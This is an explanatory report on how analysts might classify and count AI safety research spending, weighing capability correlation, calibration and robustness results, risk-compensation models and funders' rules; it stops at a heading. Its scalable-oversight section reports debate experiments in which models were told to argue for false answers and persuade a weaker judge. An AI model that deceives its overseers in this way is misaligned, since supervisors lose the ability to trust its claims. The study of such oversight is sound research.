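Temperature scaling, a way to calibrate classifiers, is the clearest case of a method that doesn't raise general capabilities. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one positive number, chosen on separate data so that confidence matches accuracy. Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, which convert to about 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which convert to about 51%, 31% and 19%. The classifier is less confident, but its answer is still "cat". Dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so accuracy stays exactly the same.

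Other calibration methods can change the answers. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several models. If one model gives cat 55% and dog 45%, and another gives cat 20% and dog 80%, the average favours dog, although the first model alone would have answered cat. Label smoothing trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence in the right label instead of 100%, which changes what the network learns. Either method could raise or lower accuracy, so a researcher has to measure the effect.

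The choice of test data also matters. In the PixMix experiments on ImageNet, mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, lowered classification error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.7%. Calibration error stayed about the same on clean photographs (5.6% without mixup, 5.8% with it) and fell from 12.0% to 7.3% on corrupted ones, but rose from 19.7% to 44.6% on paintings, cartoons and toys of the same objects. PixMix lowered calibration error in all three settings, to 3.6%, 6.3% and 11.0%.

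Researchers have since moved on to language models that state their confidence in words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from a common way of training models to reason, in which the model tries a question and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Their version makes the model state a confidence as well:

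reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly states p, the average reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This average grows with p, so the model gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. Rewarding calibration alone would be riskier. The average would be −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero whether an answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model could get the full reward by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence.

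The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, then tested it on six other benchmarks. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
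| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The apparent effect on capabilities depends heavily on the control. The new reward raised HotpotQA accuracy by 22.4 points over the base model, but nearly all of that gain comes from training on the task. The control that isolates the method is the same training without the calibration term. Against that control, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.3 points on the other benchmarks. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, adding the term changed accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7% on mathematics and from 52.5% to 50.9% elsewhere. The effect on accuracy was therefore small and inconsistent, while calibration improved clearly every time.

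The treated model wrote more before answering, about 249 tokens against 92, because it reasoned about its own uncertainty. Without that reasoning it used 113 tokens and still had a calibration error of only 0.09 on HotpotQA, so the extra writing explains little of the improvement. A variant first trained on examples of uncertainty reasoning was the best calibrated on both mathematics and other tasks, but its accuracy on the other tasks fell to 43.8%, perhaps because the extra training overwrote older knowledge.

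The separate confidence model does not change accuracy, because it only grades answers that another model has already given. But when the team sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, the result was more accurate than a plain majority vote. A test that scores only single answers would miss this gain. DARPA partly funded this work as well.

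### Preference training and other comparisons of language models

Preference training, the best-known alignment method, also made models more useful. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions. Ren and colleagues point out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so aligning a model with their preferences can also make it more capable. But a model can get a high preference score without this training, and some of the best base models in their study beat many chat models on MT-Bench. Because user approval reflects both safety and capability, an evaluation of preference training would need a separate safety measure, such as how often the model helps with harmful requests.

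Even then, a loss of capability can be mistaken for a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on harmless tasks and checked their accuracy, coherence and safety after each pass through the data. Some models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, an automated judge, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

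Harmful replies generally became more common after the first one or two training passes and less common later, so two teams that stopped at different points could reach opposite conclusions. On a general instruction-following dataset, a judge of refusals and a judge of harmful content also gave different results for the same models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings by performance on the intended task before assessing safety. Funders may also want to ask grant holders for sample replies along with the scores.

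### Subtracting the part that accuracy explains

When a method raises both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar data, an analyst may want to know how much of the second gain simply comes with the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to estimate this. They collected 204 ImageNet classifiers and took the 78 that had ordinary training and no special robustness method. From these they fitted a baseline, which predicts a classifier's accuracy on shifted data (such as newly collected photographs or video frames) from its accuracy on the usual test. Then:

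effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the baseline predicts

In an invented example, the baseline predicts 50% accuracy on shifted data for a classifier with 75% ordinary accuracy, and 53% for one with 78%. Without the new method, a model scores 75% on ordinary data and 50% on shifted data. With it, the model scores 78% and 56%. The baseline predicts three of the six points gained on shifted data from the rise in ordinary accuracy, and the other three are effective robustness.

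Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting the whole six-point change, which they call relative robustness. A method can score well on one measure and badly on the other. On one test with video frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they did better than their low ordinary accuracy would predict. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the same network with ordinary training, so a user choosing between them would be better off with the ordinary one.

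Most robustness methods in the study gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs, even if they helped on artificially damaged ones. The main exception was training on much more varied data, which a funder might easily classify as capability work. It added about one to two points for several models on newly collected photographs, though one network trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below the baseline.

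The subtraction is only as reliable as the baseline. The fitted line explained almost all the variation for one set of new photographs (r² = 1.00) but less for one set of video frames (r² = 0.83). ImageNet-A's creators chose pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so the line had to bend to fit less accurate classifiers that scored close to chance and more accurate ones whose scores rose steeply. A baseline would predict almost nothing for the tumour slides in the first section, because equally accurate classifiers performed very differently at a new hospital.

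The result also depends on the scale used to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted their lines after converting each accuracy a to ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. Extended to a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy, the invented baseline predicts 65% accuracy on shifted data if the line is straight in percentages, and about 69% if it is straight on the stretched scale. A classifier that scored 68% would therefore have 3 points of effective robustness by the first method and about −1 by the second. An analyst should avoid extending a baseline far beyond the accuracies of the models used to fit it, and should fix the scale and the list of ordinary models before looking at the treated model.

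### What the four outcomes suggest for the count

A with-and-without test has four possible outcomes, depending on whether safety and capability each improved. A change smaller than the usual variation between training runs counts as no improvement. The last two examples come from the AugMix experiments on CIFAR-10. CutMix, in the last row, replaces a patch of one training picture with a patch of another.

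| Safety | Capability | Example | Suggestion for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same or worse | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Count in full |
| Better | Better | AdvProp on EfficientNet-B7 | Count as safety work and report both changes |
| No better | Better | Cutout: clean error 5.4% → 4.9%, corrupted error 29.0% → 30.2% | Don't count on the strength of this result |
| No better | Same or worse | CutMix on one network: clean error 6.1% → 6.4%, corrupted error 30.8% → 31.3% | Decide by the grant's purpose |

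If a method improves safety but not general capabilities, there is little dispute that the work counts as safety research, although the method may go unused if it greatly reduces accuracy. If both improve, measuring effective robustness or comparing the model with a control of equal accuracy can show how much of the safety gain exceeds what the usual trend between accuracy and safety predicts. These comparisons don't settle whether the capability gain is a reason to count less of the grant as safety spending.

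If only capability improved, the result doesn't support a safety label, and an applicant who presents it as safety progress is safetywashing in Ren and colleagues' sense. The money may still belong in the total if the project was a serious attempt to make models safer. The same is true if neither safety nor capability improved, because a spending total records what funders paid for, and failed safety research costs as much as successful research. An analyst who removed failed projects would understate the spending, and would do so unevenly, because researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures.

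## Deciding whether capability correlation should lower the count

When a research line has a high capabilities correlation, or a method raises capability along with safety, an analyst has to decide whether to discount the grant by counting less than its full cost. As with the blur grant, whether the work is safety research is a separate question from whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

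### Progress that would come anyway

Ren and colleagues adapt the "Bitter Lesson", an observation about AI research in general. As computing power becomes more plentiful, methods that get the most from a fixed amount of it lose out to methods that make good use of more. As a case for discounting, the argument runs:

1. Developers will keep making models more capable, whatever safety researchers do.
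2. More capable models do better on a certain safety property.
3. The property will therefore improve without safety funding.
4. A grant for that property buys little extra safety, so it should count for less.

Ren and colleagues go only as far as step 3, so an analyst would have to defend step 4. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* gives a reason for urgency. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety researchers may have little computing power, and they shouldn't use it on goals that amount to maximising intelligence.

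The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, because safety work may have caused the improvement in newer models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than a general rise in capability would predict. Developers who had waited for capability gains instead would have seen less improvement.

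Even where greater capability makes systems safer, it may not make them safe enough. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of tasks, and people give it a million tasks a month. That makes 10,000 dangerous mistakes a month. The next model halves the rate, but people now trust it with three million tasks a month, so the number rises to 15,000 even though safety per task is perfectly correlated with capability. The improvement can also arrive too late for people who need a safe system now.

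Supporters of the test can reply that funders have to forecast somehow, and that measurement is a better guide than intuition. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two plausible arguments about adversarial robustness that reach opposite conclusions. One is that a superintelligent system wouldn't be fooled by a few altered pixels, so scale should solve the problem. The other is that optical illusions still fool people after millions of years of evolution, so the problem should persist. Nobody could have learned from either argument which robustness benchmarks track capability.

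That is a good reason to consult the correlation before awarding new grants, but it doesn't determine how large a discount should be. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that capability progress will deliver 80% of a safety improvement. To set a discount on these grounds, an analyst would have to estimate how much of the safety gain would have happened without the grant, and when.

### Capability work under a safety label

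A second reason to discount this work is that researchers gain money and standing when others regard their work as safety research. If a safety benchmark correlates with general capabilities, they can raise the score by making a model more capable and describe the result as safety progress. Funders who count such work in full will overstate safety spending and encourage more work of this kind.

Ren and colleagues call a related habit "safety by association". Readers tend to accept work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even when the same work would look like an ordinary capabilities paper under other names. Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers can keep capability gains from counting as safety progress by agreeing to test safety methods only on a fixed model, as they commonly do in anomaly detection. Once a correlated benchmark becomes popular,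 developers have a strong incentive to break the agreement and raise the score with a more capable model.

This argument matters for a spending total because a capability project doesn't become safety research when someone changes its title. But a correlation only shows where relabelling would be easy, not who has done it. Suppose ten grants of $1 million each are judged on the same highly correlated benchmark. Seven are sincere attempts to make models safer and three are relabelled capability projects, so the correct total is $7 million. Counting everything gives $10 million, while a 50% discount gives $5 million, of which $1.5 million is still capability work. Reading the ten proposals could identify the three relabelled projects, which no uniform discount can do.

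A discount would also give applicants a new reason to choose their benchmarks strategically. Ren and colleagues would welcome some of this, since they want researchers to design tests that separate safety from capabilities. But a badly designed test can also have a low correlation with capabilities, and an applicant who wants to avoid the discount has no reason to prefer a well-designed one.

### Spillover into more dangerous systems

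Some people would count a grant for less if the safety method it funds also makes models more capable, because more capable models can do more harm and the grant then adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. Ren and colleagues offer evidence that greater capability can bring greater danger, because models that become more truthful also learn more that would help someone build a weapon. They therefore reject the idea that rising capability improves every safety property at once.

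To apply this argument, an analyst needs the with-and-without test from the previous section. The argument also partly conflicts with the Bitter Lesson, which assumes that developers will raise capability whatever safety researchers do. The closer that assumption is to the truth, the less a safety grant's small contribution to capability matters. Both can be partly true, but an analyst who discounts a grant for both reasons should explain how much capability would have arrived anyway and use the same figure each time.

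Taken far enough, this line of thought leads to rejecting all safety research. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) assumes that AI threatens humanity's existence and argues that safety measures are dangerous under certain conditions. It presents this argument as a way to re-examine basic assumptions. Anyone who accepted it would have reason to oppose all safety spending, so the argument can't help an analyst choose between research lines.

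The division between safety and capabilities research may be misleading. Almost any method that makes a model do what a company wants can also help the company release products sooner and build better tools for its engineers. Interpretability research helps developers understand their models, and so improve them faster. An obedient model will help its user write code for a dangerous one. If this is right, nearly all successful safety research brings powerful AI closer, and the effect of that research depends on who uses it and for what. Faster progress isn't always worse, because powerful AI may advance more abruptly if it arrives late, after companies have built up large stocks of computing hardware.

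A spillover discount might therefore reduce almost every research line in a spending total without separating them. Safety and capability research still differ, though. Faster chips and better training algorithms advance capability without being aimed at any safety problem, while some safety methods, such as temperature scaling, leave a model's answers unchanged. The overlap also doesn't turn capability research into safety research. A forum post, *the special case fallacy*, disputes the argument that any work on capability helps because being safe is just a special case of being capable. In the post's analogy, going to the moon is a special case of getting away from the earth, and a ladder gets you further from the earth, but nobody should build ladders to reach the moon. The labels "safety" and "capability" still describe what a project set out to do, even if they are a poor guide to what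 happens when others use its results.

### Poor tests, and tests that nobody should try to beat

If a benchmark doesn't measure the property it is named after, a high correlation with capabilities is evidence against the benchmark and doesn't settle whether the research is valuable. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges in a footnote that a highly correlated benchmark might fail to capture the property and the ways it could diverge from capability.

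A sceptical funder could fairly object that if the only available test measures capability, nobody has shown that the research makes models safer, and that researchers shouldn't escape scrutiny by saying their benchmark is bad. This is a good reason to fund a better benchmark. In the meantime, the analyst can record the research line as unmeasured, since a discount would treat the faulty test's result as reliable.

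The post also distinguishes between two uses of a benchmark. Researchers try to raise their scores on a "hill-climbing" benchmark, and they use a "diagnostic" benchmark to check whether a model has passed some threshold of capability, such as being able to give useful help with a dangerous experiment. The 2024 study deals only with hill-climbing.

Scores on a good test for dangerous abilities should correlate closely with general capability, because the test is meant to warn people when those abilities appear. If a government pays a laboratory to write questions that only a model with advanced knowledge of viruses could answer, more capable models will answer more of them. An analyst who counted less of the grant as safety spending because of that correlation would discount the most effective tests the most.

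The same questions can serve both purposes. Ren and colleagues use WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, as a hill-climbing benchmark on which the goal is lower accuracy. A company could use WMDP accuracy as a diagnostic when deciding whether a new model needs extra safeguards. The analyst therefore has to look beyond the benchmark's name and find out whether a project's researchers meant to change the score or learn from it.

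### Scalable oversight as a disputed case

Scalable oversight is research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. If a model writes better programs than the people checking its work, those people need a way to tell whether it has hidden a flaw. Researchers disagree about whether work on this problem is safety research, and much of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues class GPQA and QuALITY as capability tests and many methods tested on them as capability work. They note that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for research on mathematical reasoning. They also present a broader argument against the field. Once human labels are no longer good enough to train a model, developers will need better feedback just to keep improving their products, so oversight research could later become capability research. The same discussion includes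 the opposing argument that, without some form of scalable oversight, people could not supervise a superintelligent system.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) explains how defenders of the field use such benchmarks. Because researchers can't yet study systems that broadly exceed human abilities, the paper proposes tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The non-specialists stand in for future supervisors, and researchers can check the results because specialists know the answers. The first demonstration used MMLU questions and time-limited QuALITY questions.

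In a design like this, the benchmark is the setting for the experiment. Suppose a model alone answers 60% of the questions correctly and a person alone answers 50%. Together they reach 65% under one method of supervision and 75% under another. The finding is the ten-point difference between the methods, and the model's own score stays at 60% throughout.

Ren and colleagues could answer that a person and a model who get more questions right together are just a more capable team. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), who work in the field, share part of this worry. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, they argue that the accuracy of the supervisor, whom they call the judge, is the wrong measure. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet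 chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would look very accurate without doing any supervision.

Their alternative measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the model has a small incentive to be honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however often the model is right.

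Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa's team tested several procedures on 100 mathematics questions. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued for answers. Debate, in which two models defend opposite answers, gave honesty the largest advantage. Honesty had less of an advantage when the judge could question a single adviser than when the judge decided alone, apparently because the adviser could persuade the judge. The experiment was small, and its models argued for false answers because they were told to. A model that deceived people for its own reasons might behave differently.

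A rule that discounts anything that rises with capability would count debate research for less because of the feature that makes it promising. In one result, more persuasive models gave honesty a larger advantage in debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues took this as a sign that debate may continue to work as models improve, although they offer no guarantee.

The correlations for GPQA and QuALITY therefore can't determine how to classify an oversight grant. If a project's only result is a model that scores higher in mathematics, Ren and colleagues' description fits it. If the project holds the model fixed and tests whether a supervisor can tell the model's true claims from its false ones, it is research on supervision, even if the questions come from a capability benchmark.

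### No bonus for a low or negative correlation

Even if a high correlation lowered the count, a low one would be weak grounds for raising it, because random scores usually produce a low correlation. If a benchmark gave each of 26 independent models a random score, its capabilities correlation would fall below the 2024 study's 40% cutoff about 98% of the time. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality.

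R-Judge's specificity score had almost no correlation with MMLU in the larger set of models, but as Wang and colleagues point out, a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score. The score is useful alongside a test of unsafe records, but on its own it doesn't show that a model can tell which records are harmless.

A test can be independent of capability and still not measure safety in general. Wang and colleagues could compare three agent-safety benchmarks on 18 models, and the median correlation between them was only 0.22, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another.

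A strong negative correlation is more informative, since it suggests that a problem gets worse as models improve. That is a good reason to spend more on research into sycophancy or hazardous knowledge. It doesn't justify counting a $1 million grant as $1.3 million, because the total would then exceed what funders paid, and the grant may have achieved nothing.

### When cheaper safety reduces risk

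Developers are more likely to use a safety method that has few drawbacks or makes their product better. Wider use prevents more failures, so capability spillover can increase the safety benefit of a grant. Suppose one method prevents half of the failures in systems that use it, but slows models so much that developers use it in only 10% of systems. It prevents 5% of failures overall. A second method prevents only a fifth of failures but makes models more useful, so developers use it in 80% of systems and it prevents 16% overall. A discount for spillover would favour the first method even though it prevents fewer failures.

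*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the loss of usefulness an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but suggests that it may not explain most of what makes a measure feasible. The post also argues that, if returns diminish, capability research can increase how much a reasonable developer in a hurry will give up for safety.

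A more serious reply is that useful safety methods may lead companies to take more risks. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a "ditch of danger". Companies have no reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to earn a lot of money before it is trustworthy, and the company that profits bears only part of the risk.

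Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a formal model of this problem. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with the puzzle of how progress in alignment could fail to reduce risk. In its example, researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns the method, but a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

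Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and, if there is no disaster, earn more. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. The company can then keep the same performance and be safer, or increase performance at roughly the old level of risk. Rivals put pressure on it to increase performance. Economists call this response risk compensation, and in a competitive race it can cancel the whole safety benefit.

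The outcome depends on how much room companies have to increase performance. If they are already close to a limit beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, they can't respond to a safety breakthrough by increasing performance much further, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already near the limit. If companies are moderately careful and have been holding back, a small breakthrough may only encourage them to hold back less, and total risk falls only after the cost of safety has fallen a lot.

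In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research helps push the performance limit outwards, which is a form of capability spillover. If the model included this, companies near the limit would offset some of the safety gain, though probably less than companies far from it.

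Competition isn't necessary for the effect. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done some safety work. In the simplest case, each extra unit of capability reduces the chance of a safe outcome by the same proportion, and doubling the safety work halves that proportion. With C for capability and S for safety work, this gives:

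chance of a safe outcome = e^(−C/S)

The laboratory's payoff is this chance multiplied by (C + k), where k is the value it places on a world without the system relative to a catastrophe. Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k if S is larger than k. The table uses k = 1 and shows the results with and without an upper limit of 3 on useful capability.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of a safe outcome | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of a safe outcome |
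|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

When safety work rose from 2 to 4, the laboratory tripled its capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of a safe outcome fell from 61% to 47%. If capability had stayed at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. In this example, more safety work always makes the outcome less safe if there is no limit, but with a limit, the outcome gets safer once the laboratory has nothing more to gain from extra capability.

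*Notes on risk compensation* compares this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers have more to gain from recklessness, because a little more speed can win the race.

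Whether AI developers resemble airlines or racing drivers is an open question. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint". If developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to relax, and safety work reduces risk directly. Restraint may also depend on the relationship between rivals. In the model of competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the country isn't very capable.

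A further model comes closer to the question of spillover. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer divide its computing power between safety and performance:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how much extra computing helps. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of computing, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, safety improves by about 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by about 16% if θ is 1.5.

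Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical competitors, cheaper computing makes the world safer only if θ is below α ÷ β. A safety method that made all computing more productive would have the same effect as a price cut, so its spillover would probably help under the same condition. θ may be low, or even negative, where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars. It would be high if each gain in performance created new dangers that were expensive to control. Nobody can infer θ from a capabilities correlation, because the correlation describes finished models, after developers have divided their budgets.

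Safety research that makes a disaster less likely might also backfire by removing a reason for companies to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

These models explain why a funder might want to support regulation or agreements between companies alongside technical research. They don't support a discount specifically for research that correlates with capabilities, because companies could respond to any breakthrough that makes a system safer by pushing that system harder, even if the breakthrough has no capability spillover.

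### Classification and priority in a spending total

Spending statistics usually record what money was for, so they include failed projects. A national total for cancer research also includes work that a pharmaceutical company might have paid for if the government hadn't. Leaving that work out would turn a record of spending into an estimate of its effects. By the same reasoning, a grant to make models safer belongs in a safety total even if greater capability would have brought the same improvement later.

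Applicants describe their own purposes, so if the total is based on purpose, they can relabel other work as safety research. An analyst can limit this by checking each description against the project's methods and promised results. If an applicant claims to study calibration but plans to measure only accuracy, the analyst has a reason to reclassify the grant, whatever the work's correlation with general capabilities.

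Discounting by correlation would also penalise researchers for achieving the 2024 team's ideal, a training method that ties safety to capability. Suppose a funder pays $1 million for such a method when the relevant benchmark has a correlation of 0.1 with general capabilities. Developers adopt the method, and five years later the correlation is 0.8. If the analyst then discounts spending using the new correlation, recorded spending for the original year falls, although the funder paid the same amount.

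The analyst could avoid this by using only correlations from before the grant, but those would describe an older generation of models. Ren and colleagues more sensibly conclude that once a widely used technique has tied a property to capability, researchers can work on other problems. A high correlation can then be a reason to stop funding a research line that earlier grants made successful.

The arguments about purpose and relabelling bear on classification because they concern what a project was meant to do. Evidence that a benchmark measures the wrong thing also matters, since it may undermine an applicant's claim to be working on safety. The other questions are about priority: whether progress would have come anyway, how much a method speeds up capability, whether developers will adopt it, and how their rivals will respond. The answers can justify moving next year's money, but they don't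 change what last year's grants were for. A high correlation is a reason to read a proposal more carefully before accepting its label, but whether the grant counts should depend on the proposal itself.

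## Choosing a counting rule and applying it to a real portfolio

An analyst needs a counting rule, a stated procedure for turning a list of grants into a total. The table applies four such rules to an invented $1 million grant for a robustness project. The benchmark that fits the project best has a capabilities correlation of 0.8, and the finished method raises ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

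| Counting rule | What the analyst does | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Full count by stated purpose | Counts the whole grant if its main aim is a safety property | $1 million |
| Exclusion | Leaves the grant out if it fails a test, here a correlation above 67.5% | $0 |
| Partial weight | Multiplies the grant by a weight, here 1 − 0.8 | $200,000 |
| Full count with spillover reported separately | Counts the whole grant and lists the accuracy gain beside it | $1 million, with a note |

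A counting rule can exclude spending or give it partial weight without using a correlation. In the precedents below, one from a US science agency and one from the European Union's climate budget, officials relied on judgement.

### Exclusion in a safety programme

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on safe machine learning. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The rules excluded any proposal that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

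Under this rule, a plan to reduce an image classifier's errors on blurred photographs only by training a larger model would have been ineligible. A plan to develop a method like AugMix could have qualified, even though AugMix also raised ordinary accuracy, because the word "primarily" allows some capability gains as long as they aren't the main way the work improves safety.

Reviewers had to judge this from the proposal, before any results existed. Applicants had to describe the system's components, explain in plain language what safety would mean for it, state the conditions under which it would be safe, and say how they would check. NSF returned proposals without review if any of these sections was missing. The review criteria didn't ask for a correlation with general capabilities, and Ren and colleagues had not yet published theirs.

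A correlation rule would have drawn the NSF call's boundary differently. The call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although two of the 2024 study's benchmarks for deliberate attacks, GCG and PGD, correlate negatively with capability. It included research on robustness in unfamiliar conditions, although ImageNet-A, a test of unusually hard photographs, has a 97.9% correlation with capability. An analyst therefore can't cite the call as a precedent for excluding grants by correlation.

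In the programme's first year, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to detect data unlike a system's training data. Princeton researchers planned a monitor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. University of Virginia researchers planned to find rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that it doesn't fail that way again.

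Mallon (2023) describes another of the projects in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania plan to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. They want to find out which training data is most useful for teaching a robot about safety. A record of the robot slipping on oil, for example, should be more useful than a record of it walking on flat ground. They also want the robot, once in use, to recognise situations outside its training and collect data on them for the next version.

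A robot that slips less often will probably complete more searches, so this project may well raise ordinary performance. It still fits the call, because the researchers are trying to prevent the slips directly. The 2024 correlations would be little help in classifying it, because they describe language models and image classifiers, while most of the 11 projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for controlling them.

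### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

In more recent calls, funders tend to consider whether someone else would pay for the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI agents and people interact, tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, according to its *Research Grants 2025*. It is therefore unlikely to pay for research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents. The foundation admits that it is often hard to judge whether work would happen anyway.

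Reviewers for a joint 2026 funding call consider whether a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists this formal criterion as "philanthropic fit". The call's funders include the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and a UK public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The UK AI Security Institute offers grants of up to £200,000 with a similar condition. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for applicants, says proposals should offer research that would not otherwise take place.

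Research can have commercial value without making models more capable, or the reverse. A hospital might pay more for a diagnostic model that states its confidence accurately, even if the developer used temperature scaling, which leaves every answer unchanged. A university might publish a training method that makes every company's models more capable and earn nothing from it. Asking about commercial interest therefore helps a funder set priorities, but it doesn't determine how an analyst should classify a grant.

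Schmidt Sciences also ran its own call for research on trustworthy AI in 2026, with grants from under $1 million to more than $5 million. Its selection criteria address the quality of benchmarks but don't limit capability gains. A proposal for a new benchmark is unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the benchmark measures the intended property, predicts behaviour in use, and remains valid when people try to raise their scores on it.

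Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for this call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, comes closer to the correlation test. It includes the question of what evidence would distinguish a real change in a model's learned goals from better performance on familiar kinds of data. The programme's description, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, also lists a preference for approaches that are "resistant to obsolescence" as the technology changes. Research that general progress will soon make unnecessary would do badly on that criterion, but applicants don't have to supply a correlation to show that theirs will still be needed.

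Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which had about $40 million to spend over five months, selected proposals mainly by topic. It listed 21 research areas, with eligibility criteria for each in a separate guide. It marked the areas the organisation most wanted to fund and set a higher bar for a few others. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it issued the call partly because many current safety techniques will probably stop working once AI systems can outsmart the people supervising them. That concern is about capability gains breaking a safety method, whereas the correlation test looks for capability gains that make one unnecessary.

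### Partial weights in the EU's climate budget

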